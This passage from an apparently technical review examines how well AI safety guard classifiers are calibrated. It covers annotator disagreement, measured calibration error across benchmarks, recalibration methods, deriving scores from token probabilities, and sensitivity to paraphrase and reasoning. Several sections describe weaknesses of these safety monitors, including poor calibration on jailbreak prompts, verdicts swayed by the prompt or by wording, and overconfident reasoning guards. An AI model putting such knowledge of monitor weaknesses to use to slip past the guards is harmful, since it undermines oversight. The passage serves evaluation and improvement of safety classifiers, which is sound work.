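A system can also decline to give a verdict instead of adjusting the score. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) trains one model on majority votes and a second to predict the distribution of annotators' labels. If the two outputs are too far apart, the system abstains. For example, if the first model gives a text an unsafe score of 0.95 and the second predicts that 60% of annotators would label it unsafe, the distance is 0.35, and a system with a threshold of 0.2 would abstain.

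For sentence pairs, they trained the second model on the 100 labels per item in ChaosNLI. No hate speech dataset had more than five labels per text, so they chose annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts, trained a small network to imitate each one, and combined the networks' predictions. On sentence pairs, the method outperformed earlier ways of deciding when to abstain, and on hate speech it was competitive with them. The data may explain the difference, since imitating a few annotators is a poor substitute for collecting labels from 100 people.

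Distance alone does not make the system abstain on contested texts. If the model's score and the predicted crowd score are both 0.5, the distance is zero and the system still gives a verdict, even though the two labels are equally likely. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tried adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty.

A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to where people disagree. Lai and colleagues tested four small open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on their four datasets. The models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. But the models also made what the paper calls ghost predictions, which are answers that no annotator had given, and the larger models were more confident in these than the smaller ones. This weakens the case for treating a model's confident disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is wrong, at least for models not trained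 on the task. The number of ghost predictions is a poor measure of a model, because it depends on how many people rated each text. Ghost predictions were rarest in the dataset with 32 annotators per text, where the annotators had together used 92% of the available answers.

Lai and colleagues also report that the models' behaviour least resembles that of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, but the evidence is thin. They ranked annotators by similarity to each model and counted how many of each group fell in the most similar quarter. Chance alone would put 25% of each group there, and the share for these men was about 22%. With 169 men in the group, that is only one standard error below 25%. The share was nearly identical for all four models when their behaviour was measured on the three datasets that these men had not labelled, but it ranged from 13% to 27% across models when measured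 on the one they had.

### When disagreement counts as error

One position is that the safety policy should determine the label. A guard model enforces rules, so someone whose text it blocks can reasonably ask which rule the text broke, and the percentage of annotators who disliked the text doesn't answer that. If the policy allows a chatbot to change the subject, annotators who mark that as unsafe aren't applying the policy, and a score that reflects their votes is wrong. On this view, the 34% gap between experts and crowd in DICES is a reason to train annotators better or to rely on experts.

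*Whose Gold?* (2026) sums up the opposing position as the view that disagreement is signal and not noise. This view starts from the limits of written policies. A policy that bans "offensive language", for example, leaves open whether quoting a slur in a history lesson breaks it. Someone has to decide, and experts are a small group with their own values. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups consider some responses unsafe that the overall majority calls safe, so a label chosen by majority vote leaves out those groups' objections.

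Both positions are right about some texts, depending on whether the policy determines an answer. If a response gives working instructions for a weapon that the policy names, annotators who passed it because the steps looked vague made an error. The label should be "unsafe", and the corrections for label noise apply. If the policy refers to people's reactions, as a ban on "content that users would find degrading" does, the score should estimate the share of people who object. An operator who wants to block anything that at least a fifth of users would find harmful also needs scores calibrated to the distribution of annotators' labels, because majority-vote labels don't show how many annotators disagreed.

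The share must then be measured among annotators who represent the system's users. As its title indicates, *Whose Gold?* is about large disagreements between annotator pools on individual items. A score calibrated to raters in one country may not match the views of users in another.

Many disputes fall between these cases. The policy's owners should first read the texts that careful annotators disagree about. Where they can state a rule that decides the case, they should add it to the policy and have those texts labelled again. Any disagreement that remains after that is real. A calibration set can include both kinds of text, with the policy's label for texts the policy settles and a randomly chosen annotator's label for the rest.

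## Calibration measured on released guard models

Researchers usually measure a guard model's calibration on public benchmarks with one label per text, so the results reflect errors in the labels as well as faults in the model. Published values of expected calibration error (ECE) for released guards range from zero to about 77%, and the same guard can be well calibrated on one benchmark and poorly calibrated on another.

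### Nine guard models on 12 benchmarks

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad study of calibration in guard models, testing nine models on 12 public datasets. Six of the models classify both prompts and responses, and the other three classify only responses. The study computed ECE on confidence with 15 bins.

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge the lowest on responses, 11.4%. The highest average was about 28% on each task. A single model's ECE also varied widely across datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI.

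On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, although they exempt MD-Judge and the two Aegis models in an appendix.

Some of the calibration error that Liu and colleagues report must come from underconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average. An ECE above the model's error rate must therefore include some underconfidence. Liu and colleagues publish error rates for three versions of Llama Guard on 11 datasets, and the ECE is higher in 27 of the 33 cases. For example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 99 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, an error rate of 1%, but had an ECE of 7.6%. If both figures are right, it was mostly underconfident on that dataset.

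The guards were much worse calibrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The six models that classify both prompts and responses had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 51% on jailbreak prompts and 20% on the responses to them. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from the training data than the responses do.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. One guard, HarmBench-Mistral, had an ECE of 3% on responses from Qwen and 30% on responses from Solar. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so smaller differences could be due to chance. Most guards had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models refused the harmful requests and a clear refusal is easy to classify. An operator who replaces the main model should therefore measure the guard's calibration again.

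### Blank messages and blank responses

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on a prompt containing just a single space. The probability of "safe" was 99.5% for WildGuard, 90.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 29.4% for the stricter Aegis model. When the prompt was the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 92.0% for WildGuard, 53.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 9.5% for the stricter Aegis model.

Next, they paired a blank response with 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. A blank response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3's average probability that it was safe dropped from 63% after safe prompts to 16% after unsafe ones. The model was partly classifying the prompt when it should have judged only the response.

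In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found the same fault when they tested real responses. They paired each harmless response first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, WildGuard's share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 31 percentage points and Qwen3Guard's by 42. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

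### Three ways to recalibrate a guard

Liu and colleagues tried three recalibration methods. The first was temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions resemble dangerous ones, and applied it to every other dataset.

The second, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. It takes the model's answer to a blank input as a measure of its default preference, divides each class's probability by the probability that the blank received, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If s is the unsafe score of a text and s₀ that of the blank, the new score s′ satisfies

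$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\Big/\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

The third, batch calibration, uses the same formula, but s₀ is the average unsafe score over a batch of unlabelled texts. Unlike temperature scaling, both of these methods can change verdicts.

The table shows the average ECE, in percent, over the six models tested on prompts and the nine tested on responses.

| Task | No change | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
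|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Responses | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Contextual calibration gave the lowest ECE on prompts for four of the six models, but it raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave the blank prompt an unsafe score of 0.005, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199, and a text that scored 0.01 now scores 0.67. This reduced ECE to almost zero on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset. A blank prompt is safe, so a low unsafe score for it can be correct, and adjusting for that score can then make the model less accurate. *UniGuard*, which uses contextual calibration as a baseline, nonetheless describes the blank prompt as a way to detect a default preference for "safe" or "unsafe".

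Batch calibration distorts scores when one class dominates the batch. If every prompt in a batch is harmful and the model correctly gives each one a 0.95 probability of harm, the method lowers all the scores to 0.50. On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%. It should raise ECE similarly in live traffic, where nearly all texts are safe.

Temperature scaling was the safest of the three methods, but its gains were small. They were larger when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the same source as the test data. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 28.6% without scaling, 26.0% with a temperature fitted on XSTest, and 19.9% with one fitted on WildGuardMix.

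Much of the remaining error comes from applying one temperature to both verdicts. On those prompts, Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones and flagged only 2% of the safe ones. As a result, about 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right, but only 67% of its "safe" verdicts were. A temperature high enough to correct the overconfidence of the "safe" verdicts makes the "unsafe" ones underconfident. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, could treat the two verdicts differently, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

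### Models that err in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag*, Hu's benchmark, pools about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven datasets. Hu tested four guards and six general-purpose open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, none of them recent. The table shows the results for the general-purpose models. "Token" confidence comes from the probabilities of the two answer options, and "stated" confidence is a number from 1 to 10 that the model writes next to its verdict.

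| Model | False alarms | Misses | Token ECE | Stated ECE | Fitted temperature | Token ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
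| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Hu reports that all six guard models were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 94% and a mean accuracy of 74%. This 20-point gap equals their average ECE, so overconfidence accounts for almost all of the ECE here, unlike in the study by Liu and colleagues.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The pooled ECE doesn't show this difference. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, while OLMo's was 0.31 and 0.06. Operators don't know an item's true class in advance, so splitting the results by the model's verdict is more useful to them. The error rates imply that only 52% of the items Llama flagged were harmful. For OLMo, they imply that 82% of flagged items were harmful and 62% of passed items were benign.

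Whether a model errs toward false alarms or misses depends partly on the format of the question. The models chose between option A, which flagged the item, and option B, which passed it. When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three datasets, the direction of error reversed in four of the 12 cases. On descriptions of moral and immoral actions, OLMo's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Rewording the policy reversed the direction only once.

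Fitting one temperature per model cut token ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a far larger gain than Liu and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the rest, so both halves had the same mix of sources and classes. An operator whose traffic differs from the calibration set will likely see a smaller gain.

Class balance matters most here. WildGuard, one of Hu's four guards, flagged 13% of benign items and missed 11% of harmful ones. On balanced data, about 87% of its flags are correct. If 5% of live texts were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, only 26% of its flags would be correct. A score calibrated on the benchmark would then be much too high in live use.

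### Stated confidence and dedicated guards

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token confidence for all six models, but token confidence was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Hu ranked the items by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident items as more items were included, and averaged those rates. Token confidence gave the lower average for every model. After scaling with a single temperature, token confidence also had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model except OLMo. Stated confidence is therefore mainly useful when a provider hides the token probabilities.

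All four guards had a lower ECE than the general-purpose models' average, which was 0.205 after Hu excluded the dataset on moral actions. Aegis had an ECE of 0.076, WildGuard 0.092, Llama Guard 3 0.155 and ShieldGemma 0.178. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 5% of benign items but missed 35% and 50% of harmful ones, respectively. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. Without the overlapping cases, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

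### A guard that scores the text instead of the verdict

Most guards read a text and predict a verdict. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard to do the reverse. It hides about 15% of the words it is judging and tries to fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The unsafe score depends on which assumption predicts the real words better:

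$$s=\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})+P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe})}$$

The model estimates both probabilities from three random choices of hidden words. The formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so an operator would have to lower the scores where unsafe texts are rare.

Across seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 followed with 0.095 and WildGuard with 0.109. Qwen3Guard's largest version had 0.138, and the smaller Granite Guardian had 0.258.

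Lek and colleagues were comparing their own model, LLaDA-Guard, with its competitors, and its average ECE was less than one percentage point better than Llama Guard 3's. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, and its average is good because it did badly on none. The researchers also ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which probably raised its ECE on the benchmark made up of harmless prompts. They compared the new scoring method with ordinary verdicts from the same model weights only on ranking and F1, so it is uncertain how much of the better calibration comes from the method.

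*Safety Reconstructed* also introduces an overconfident error rate, the share of test texts that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Two guards can have the same ECE but different overconfident error rates. For example, a guard that is always certain and right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.05 and an overconfident error rate of 5%, while a guard that always has a confidence of 0.80 and is right 75% of the time has the same ECE but a rate of zero. LLaDA-Guard had a low overconfident error rate, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. Wrong labels affect this measure strongly, because each one causes a correct and confident verdict to be counted as a confident error. For a flawless guard that is always certain, the rate equals the share of wrong labels.

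Log loss is also sensitive to confident errors. Llama Guard 4 had an ordinary ECE of 0.127, but its average log loss was 1.69, while every other guard's was 0.65 or lower. It presumably made some predictions with near certainty that didn't match the labels.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces a guard for text and images and reports an even lower ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. However, a version of the guard that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

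### Different results for the same guard

Liu et al. and Lek et al. both tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on four of the same benchmarks. The table gives their ECE values in percent.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13.9 | 7.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| ToxicChat | 14.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 8.0 |
| XSTest | 13.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
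| BeaverTails | 32.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.7 |

The values from Liu and colleagues are always higher, often about twice as high. Both studies used the published labels, so the labels cannot explain the gap. Differences in the instructions given to the guards or in how the researchers read the probabilities seem more likely. The lower values for Llama Guard 3 are all below the error rates that Liu and colleagues report, so overconfidence alone could account for them, but not for the higher values.

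The ranking of the guards also varies between tests. WildGuard was better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on average in Hu's test and slightly worse in Lek and colleagues' test. On BeaverTails, however, Llama Guard 3 is poorly calibrated in every measurement. *Guarding the Meaning* reports an ECE of 0.23 to 0.25 even after training that improved the model's calibration.

### How much of the overconfidence could come from wrong labels

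If a random share e of the test labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy A appears more overconfident by e(2A − 1). Estimating this effect requires a label error rate for the same benchmark and task, and few such rates exist.

The closest match is Hu's check of how well the source labels fit the two classes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, without seeing the recorded labels. Hu reports each model's agreement with the recorded labels beyond chance, which implies that GPT-5.5 disputed 8 labels (5%) and Claude disputed 10 (7%). About half of the disputes were in the Aegis dataset, where the two models rejected 4 and 5 of the 25 labels and almost always agreed with each other.

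Suleymanov and colleagues audited a sample of BeaverTails and changed 14.7% of its labels. The table is based on label error rates of 6% for Hu's items and 14.7% for BeaverTails, with errors assumed to be random. The last row combines accuracy from Liu and colleagues with ECE from Lek and colleagues.

| Model and test | Assumed label errors | Measured accuracy | ECE (points) | Part due to label errors (points) |
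|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, *Safety-Flag* | 6% | 86.4% | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, *Safety-Flag* | 6% | 82.7% | 16.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *Safety-Flag* | 6% | 53.6% | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 14.7% | 72.8% | 26.6 | 9.5 |

Wrong labels would account for two-fifths of the measured overconfidence of Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model, and almost none of Llama-3.1-8B's. When a model is right about half the time, wrong labels cause about as many of its correct answers to be scored as errors as errors to be scored as correct. As guards become more accurate, label errors will make up a larger part of their measured ECE.

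On BeaverTails, a perfectly calibrated guard with a confidence of 0.95 would appear 13 points overconfident at the audited label error rate. Five of the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues tested had a lower ECE than that, including WildGuard at 12.7%, so the benchmark provides only weak evidence that these five guards are overconfident at all.

The same calculation fails for ToxicChat. At the audited error rate of 14.4%, a flawless guard would match only 85.6% of the labels, but Llama Guard 3 matched 89% and the first Llama Guard matched 92%. The audit judged the chatbot's responses, whereas these guards classified the users' prompts, so the audit's error rate does not apply to the guards' results.

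Even for BeaverTails, the rate is a rough estimate, because the audit covered only disagreements in a sample of 150 items. Sampling error alone allows a rate anywhere from about 9% to 20%. Hu's check found one or two disputed labels among 25, which suggests a lower rate, but a sample that small is compatible with either figure.

The assumption that label errors are random matters even more. At an error rate of 14.7%, Llama Guard 3's true overconfidence on BeaverTails could range from 12 points, if it is right on every mislabelled text, to 41 points, if it repeats every wrong label. If WildGuard's whole ECE reflects confidence above measured accuracy, its range runs from slight underconfidence to 27 points of overconfidence.

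Some overconfidence is not caused by label errors. Neither of Hu's two judges disputed any of the 25 XSTest labels they checked, yet Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the dataset's harmless prompts and had an ECE of 0.46.

The estimates also treat every disputed label as wrong, but careful annotators would probably split on some of these texts. For those texts, a confidence of 99% is too high whichever label the benchmark records, so that part of the gap is the model's error.

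## When the classifier is a language model: where its probability comes from

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It has no built-in output for the probability that a text is unsafe, so whoever runs the classifier has to calculate an unsafe score from the token probabilities. Different ways of calculating it can give different scores for the same text.

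### From next-token probabilities to an unsafe score

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, describe a common method. They give the model the text and the instructions, then begin its answer for it, so that the next token has to be the verdict. They read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that position, convert them to probabilities and rescale the two to add up to 1. The score then depends only on the difference between the two logits:

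$$s=\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe})+P(\text{safe})}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

Here z_u and z_s are the logits of the two labels. With logits of 12.1 and 11.0, the score is 0.75.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 0.45 |
| "safe" | 0.15 |
| "Safe" | 0.09 |
| "Unsafe" | 0.03 |
| Everything else | 0.28 |

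The two lower-case labels give a score of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict, which gives 0.48/0.72 = 0.67. Both calculations discard the 0.28 that the model assigned to tokens expressing neither verdict.

The loss is harmless when the discarded share is small, and Chegini and colleagues found that the label probabilities usually added up to nearly 1. A large discarded share can mean that the model was about to refuse, explain itself or give a different answer. For example, Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial". If it gives "controversial" 0.85, "unsafe" 0.12 and "safe" 0.03, rescaling the last two gives an unsafe score of 0.80. The right score is 0.12 for an operator who allows controversial texts and 0.97 for one who blocks them.

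When a guard answers with a category, its probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that picks one code from a long list, with one code for "safe" and the others for kinds of harm. Suppose it gives "safe" a probability of 0.40, malicious code 0.30, hacker attack 0.20 and access control 0.10. Its most likely answer is "safe", although the harmful categories together have a probability of 0.60.

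Some services also limit access to the probabilities. The commercial service in *Auditing the Judge* returns only the 20 most likely tokens. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.97 and the last token on the list has 0.0001, a missing "safe" can have at most 0.0001, so the analyst knows only that the score is above 0.9998. The analyst can block the text on that basis but can't rank it against other confident cases.

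The probability also depends on which token position it is read from. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a language model judged claims by answering with one of four letters. The chosen letter was not always the first token, so a program that read a fixed position would sometimes have read the wrong token. At the letter's position, the next most likely tokens were punctuation and fragments of words. The other three letters each had a probability below one in ten billion, so rescaling over the four letters would have shown complete certainty.

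Finally, a model may prefer one label word regardless of the text. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) found that scores on reasoning questions could collapse onto a single label even when the model had the information to answer correctly. It suggests checking how often the model chooses each label, then adding a constant fitted on unlabelled examples to the scores. This resembles batch calibration and probably carries the same risk when nearly all texts are safe.

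### Heads, stated confidence and repeated samples

A developer can also attach a classification head, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and returns a probability. The developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or can sample several answers and count how many agree.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several such signals on question answering. A model with 2 billion parameters answered 10,705 test questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and got 81% right. They then tested how well each signal predicted which answers were right. The trained head had only 2,305 parameters. The text-only classifier, a random forest, used the question, passage and answer but not the model's internals. Laya, the encoder from the earlier experiments with corrupted labels, was not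 trained for this task.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Area under ROC curve | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 23% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Same model grading in a second call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
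| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% |

Resolution, the discrimination term of the Brier score, is the squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged over all items. It is zero if every bin has the same accuracy. Its maximum here is about 0.16, which it would reach if the scores separated right and wrong answers perfectly.

The three signals with the lowest ECE were the least useful for deciding which answers to accept. The stated confidences took only eight values and clustered near the overall accuracy, which keeps ECE low but gives little information about any particular answer. Platt scaling cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers, and no signal had an ECE above 0.020 after the same scaling. The scaled signals' Brier scores ranged from 0.09 for the head to 0.15 for stated confidence.

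Alves and Vermeersch give two reasons why the head was underconfident. They had given correct answers less weight in training, and each training question had only one reference answer, while the test questions had several. A correct answer worded differently from the reference could therefore count as wrong in training. This label noise lowers scores, as the theory predicts.

The results may not carry over to guards. Alves and Vermeersch tested one small model, and a larger model's stated confidence might be better. They averaged log-probabilities over the words of an answer, whereas a guard's score usually comes from one label. When they averaged over the whole output, including its formatting and a longer explanation, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The head was also much less useful on six unfamiliar datasets. Its average area under the curve was still 0.82, but it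 could accept only 21% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a threshold chosen on the new data.

Chegini and colleagues compared label tokens with stated confidence on safety data. They measured recall, the share of unsafe texts the model flags, at a threshold that flags at most 1% of safe texts. The table shows averages over nine test sets for QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
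|---|---|---|
| Label tokens | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence ranked texts much as the label tokens did, but its recall without reasoning was zero on five of the nine test sets. Ties explain this. Suppose 30 of 1,000 safe texts and 500 of 1,000 unsafe texts receive the verdict "unsafe" with a stated confidence of 100. Because these 530 texts are tied, the operator can only flag all of them or none. Flagging all of them would cause 30 false alarms, and a 1% budget allows ten, so recall within the budget is zero. Hu's results, where stated confidence had the lower ECE but ranked verdicts less well, fit this pattern.

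Repeated samples add little when a guard answers without reasoning. The share of sampled verdicts that are "unsafe" only estimates the probability the guard gives that label, which the analyst could read directly. If that probability is 0.9, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.09. Alves and Vermeersch left out repeated sampling because it requires generating every answer several times.

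Sampling is more useful for estimating how likely a model is to produce something unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates this risk by sampling a model's continuations, labelling them with an automatic judge and training a predictor on features of the model's output distribution. On one dataset, the predictor's ECE was between 0.7% and 2.8% for three target models. These figures measure agreement with the judge's labels, so they would not reveal mistakes the predictor learned from the judge.

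### What changes the score when the text stays the same

A guard's score is the probability of a label given everything in its input, including the instructions and the policy. Chegini and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain. On ToxicChat, setting that percentage to 90% raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% when the model reasoned first. Without reasoning, the gains were smaller or absent. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so the added sentence must have changed the ranking or broken ties. Temperature scaling can't reproduce or undo that change.

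Many guards now accept a policy at run time, but they combine it with their default rules in different ways. *DynaGuard* (2025) gives a prompt for Llama Guard that adds the operator's policy as a fifteenth category after 14 standard ones, so "unsafe" covers a violation of either set of rules. The guard in *SingGuard* (2026) replaces its default policy with the operator's, so "unsafe" should refer only to the new rules. An operator who moves a policy from one guard to the other therefore changes what the score means. Even with one guard, a temperature fitted under one policy may be wrong under another, because both the right answers and the input have changed.

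Word order can also affect a guard's verdict. Lek and colleagues gave four guards three versions of a prompt about credit card details, revealing each version from left to right and recording the unsafe score as they went. The phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdicts, and moving it within the prompt could reverse them. However, the versions did not all have the same meaning, and the researchers chose them to illustrate a weakness that their own guard was meant to avoid.

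### A test with paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* tests the effect of wording more systematically. Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research used the small language model Qwen 1.5 4B to write responses based on a hate-speech dataset, paraphrase them and filter out paraphrases that changed the meaning. They scored the results with six guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a 0.98 probability of being safe, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41.

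A response counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases fell on the other side of 0.5. For every guard, fewer than 1% of the responses that first scored at least 0.75 for "safe" flipped. Of those that first scored 0.25 or less, 36% to 75% flipped, depending on the guard. Of the uncertain responses in between, 24% to 83% did. The lowest-scoring group was probably small, since several of its percentages are round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75.

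Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard to give all versions of a response the same score, which requires no safety labels. The training loss is the average absolute distance between the scores and a common target. Suppose five versions have "safe" probabilities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The target could be their mean, 0.37, or their median, 0.15. Pinneri and Louizos's own rule instead chooses a percentile based on the shape of the distribution. Here a few versions score much higher than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.12. If a few versions scored much lower than the rest, it would be the 75th percentile, and for a symmetric set it would be roughly the 40th.

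Training towards the mean raised scores, and for some guards it left no response in the confidently unsafe group. It also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails by about 1% of its original value on average. The rule based on shape raised accuracy by about 2.5% of its original value, or 1.6 percentage points.

The reported reduction of about 58% in variability is the average of six relative reductions, ranging from 45% to 81%, in the guards' flip rates. Each guard's flip rate is an unweighted average over the three groups, which makes it hard to interpret. Temperature scaling cannot change any verdict at 0.5, yet it lowered this measure from 36% to 21% because it moved responses between groups. Dividing the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem. Under that division, training reduced the flip rate among responses first called unsafe from 68% to 45% on average, but it raised the rate among responses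 first called safe for five of the six guards. For the larger Llama Guard, the latter rate rose from 0.5% to 1.6%.

The calibration gains in the detailed BeaverTails results are also smaller than the headline figure of "up to 40%". The largest reduction in ECE was about 35%, from 0.28 to 0.19, for the smaller Llama Guard. For the larger one, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.18 with the rule based on shape, but only to 0.23 with the mean and 0.25 with the median. ECE rose for both Granite Guardian models, which were already well calibrated.

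| Treatment | Average ECE over the six guards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| Consistency training | 0.24 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.14 |

Temperature scaling alone improved calibration more than consistency training alone, even though the temperature reached its upper limit of 5 for four of the six original guards. The two methods worked best together, perhaps because training, unlike temperature scaling, can change the order of the scores.

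Some of the flips may have been correct, because the filter was unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, human ratings confirmed only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent. A strict confidence cutoff raised this to 83% but rejected most true paraphrases. In one pair from the study, a sentence about people being required to return to their "national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country," and Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt, so a lower score seems reasonable. Training on such a pair pulls together scores that ought to differ.

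### Why reasoning makes the final token certain

A reasoning guard writes out an argument before it gives its verdict. The probability of "unsafe" for a text x is then an average over all the arguments r that the guard might write:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,r)$$

The final token's probability is only the last factor, the probability of the label given the one argument that the guard wrote. Suppose the guard has a 70% chance of writing an argument that a text is unsafe, after which "unsafe" has a probability of 0.99, and a 30% chance of writing an argument that it is safe, after which "unsafe" has a probability of 0.01. The average is about 0.70, but a single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01. Once the argument has reached a conclusion, the verdict token, as *Cherry-pick Override* puts it, "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it".

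Chegini and colleagues followed this process by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless prompt, the unsafe score rose from 9% to 99%. The average score also rose steadily across safe texts that the model ended up flagging, meaning those with final scores above 0.5. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting texts with high final scores would produce a rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random.

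The spread of scores over all texts is better evidence. With reasoning, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave most texts a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including texts it misclassified. Without reasoning, it scored many texts between 0.3 and 0.7. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall over nine safety test sets was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. An operator who wants few false alarms from the reasoning version has to set the threshold among scores that are nearly all close to 1.

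*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, by Dongbin Na, reports an even more extreme case. The paper introduces ResponseGuard, the text-and-image guard with the low ECE of 4.3%, which produces its verdict from a classification head in a single pass. It compares ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard that generates about 238 tokens before each verdict. GuardReasoner-VL's scores were zero or one 99.8% of the time, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-alarm rate was limited to 1%.

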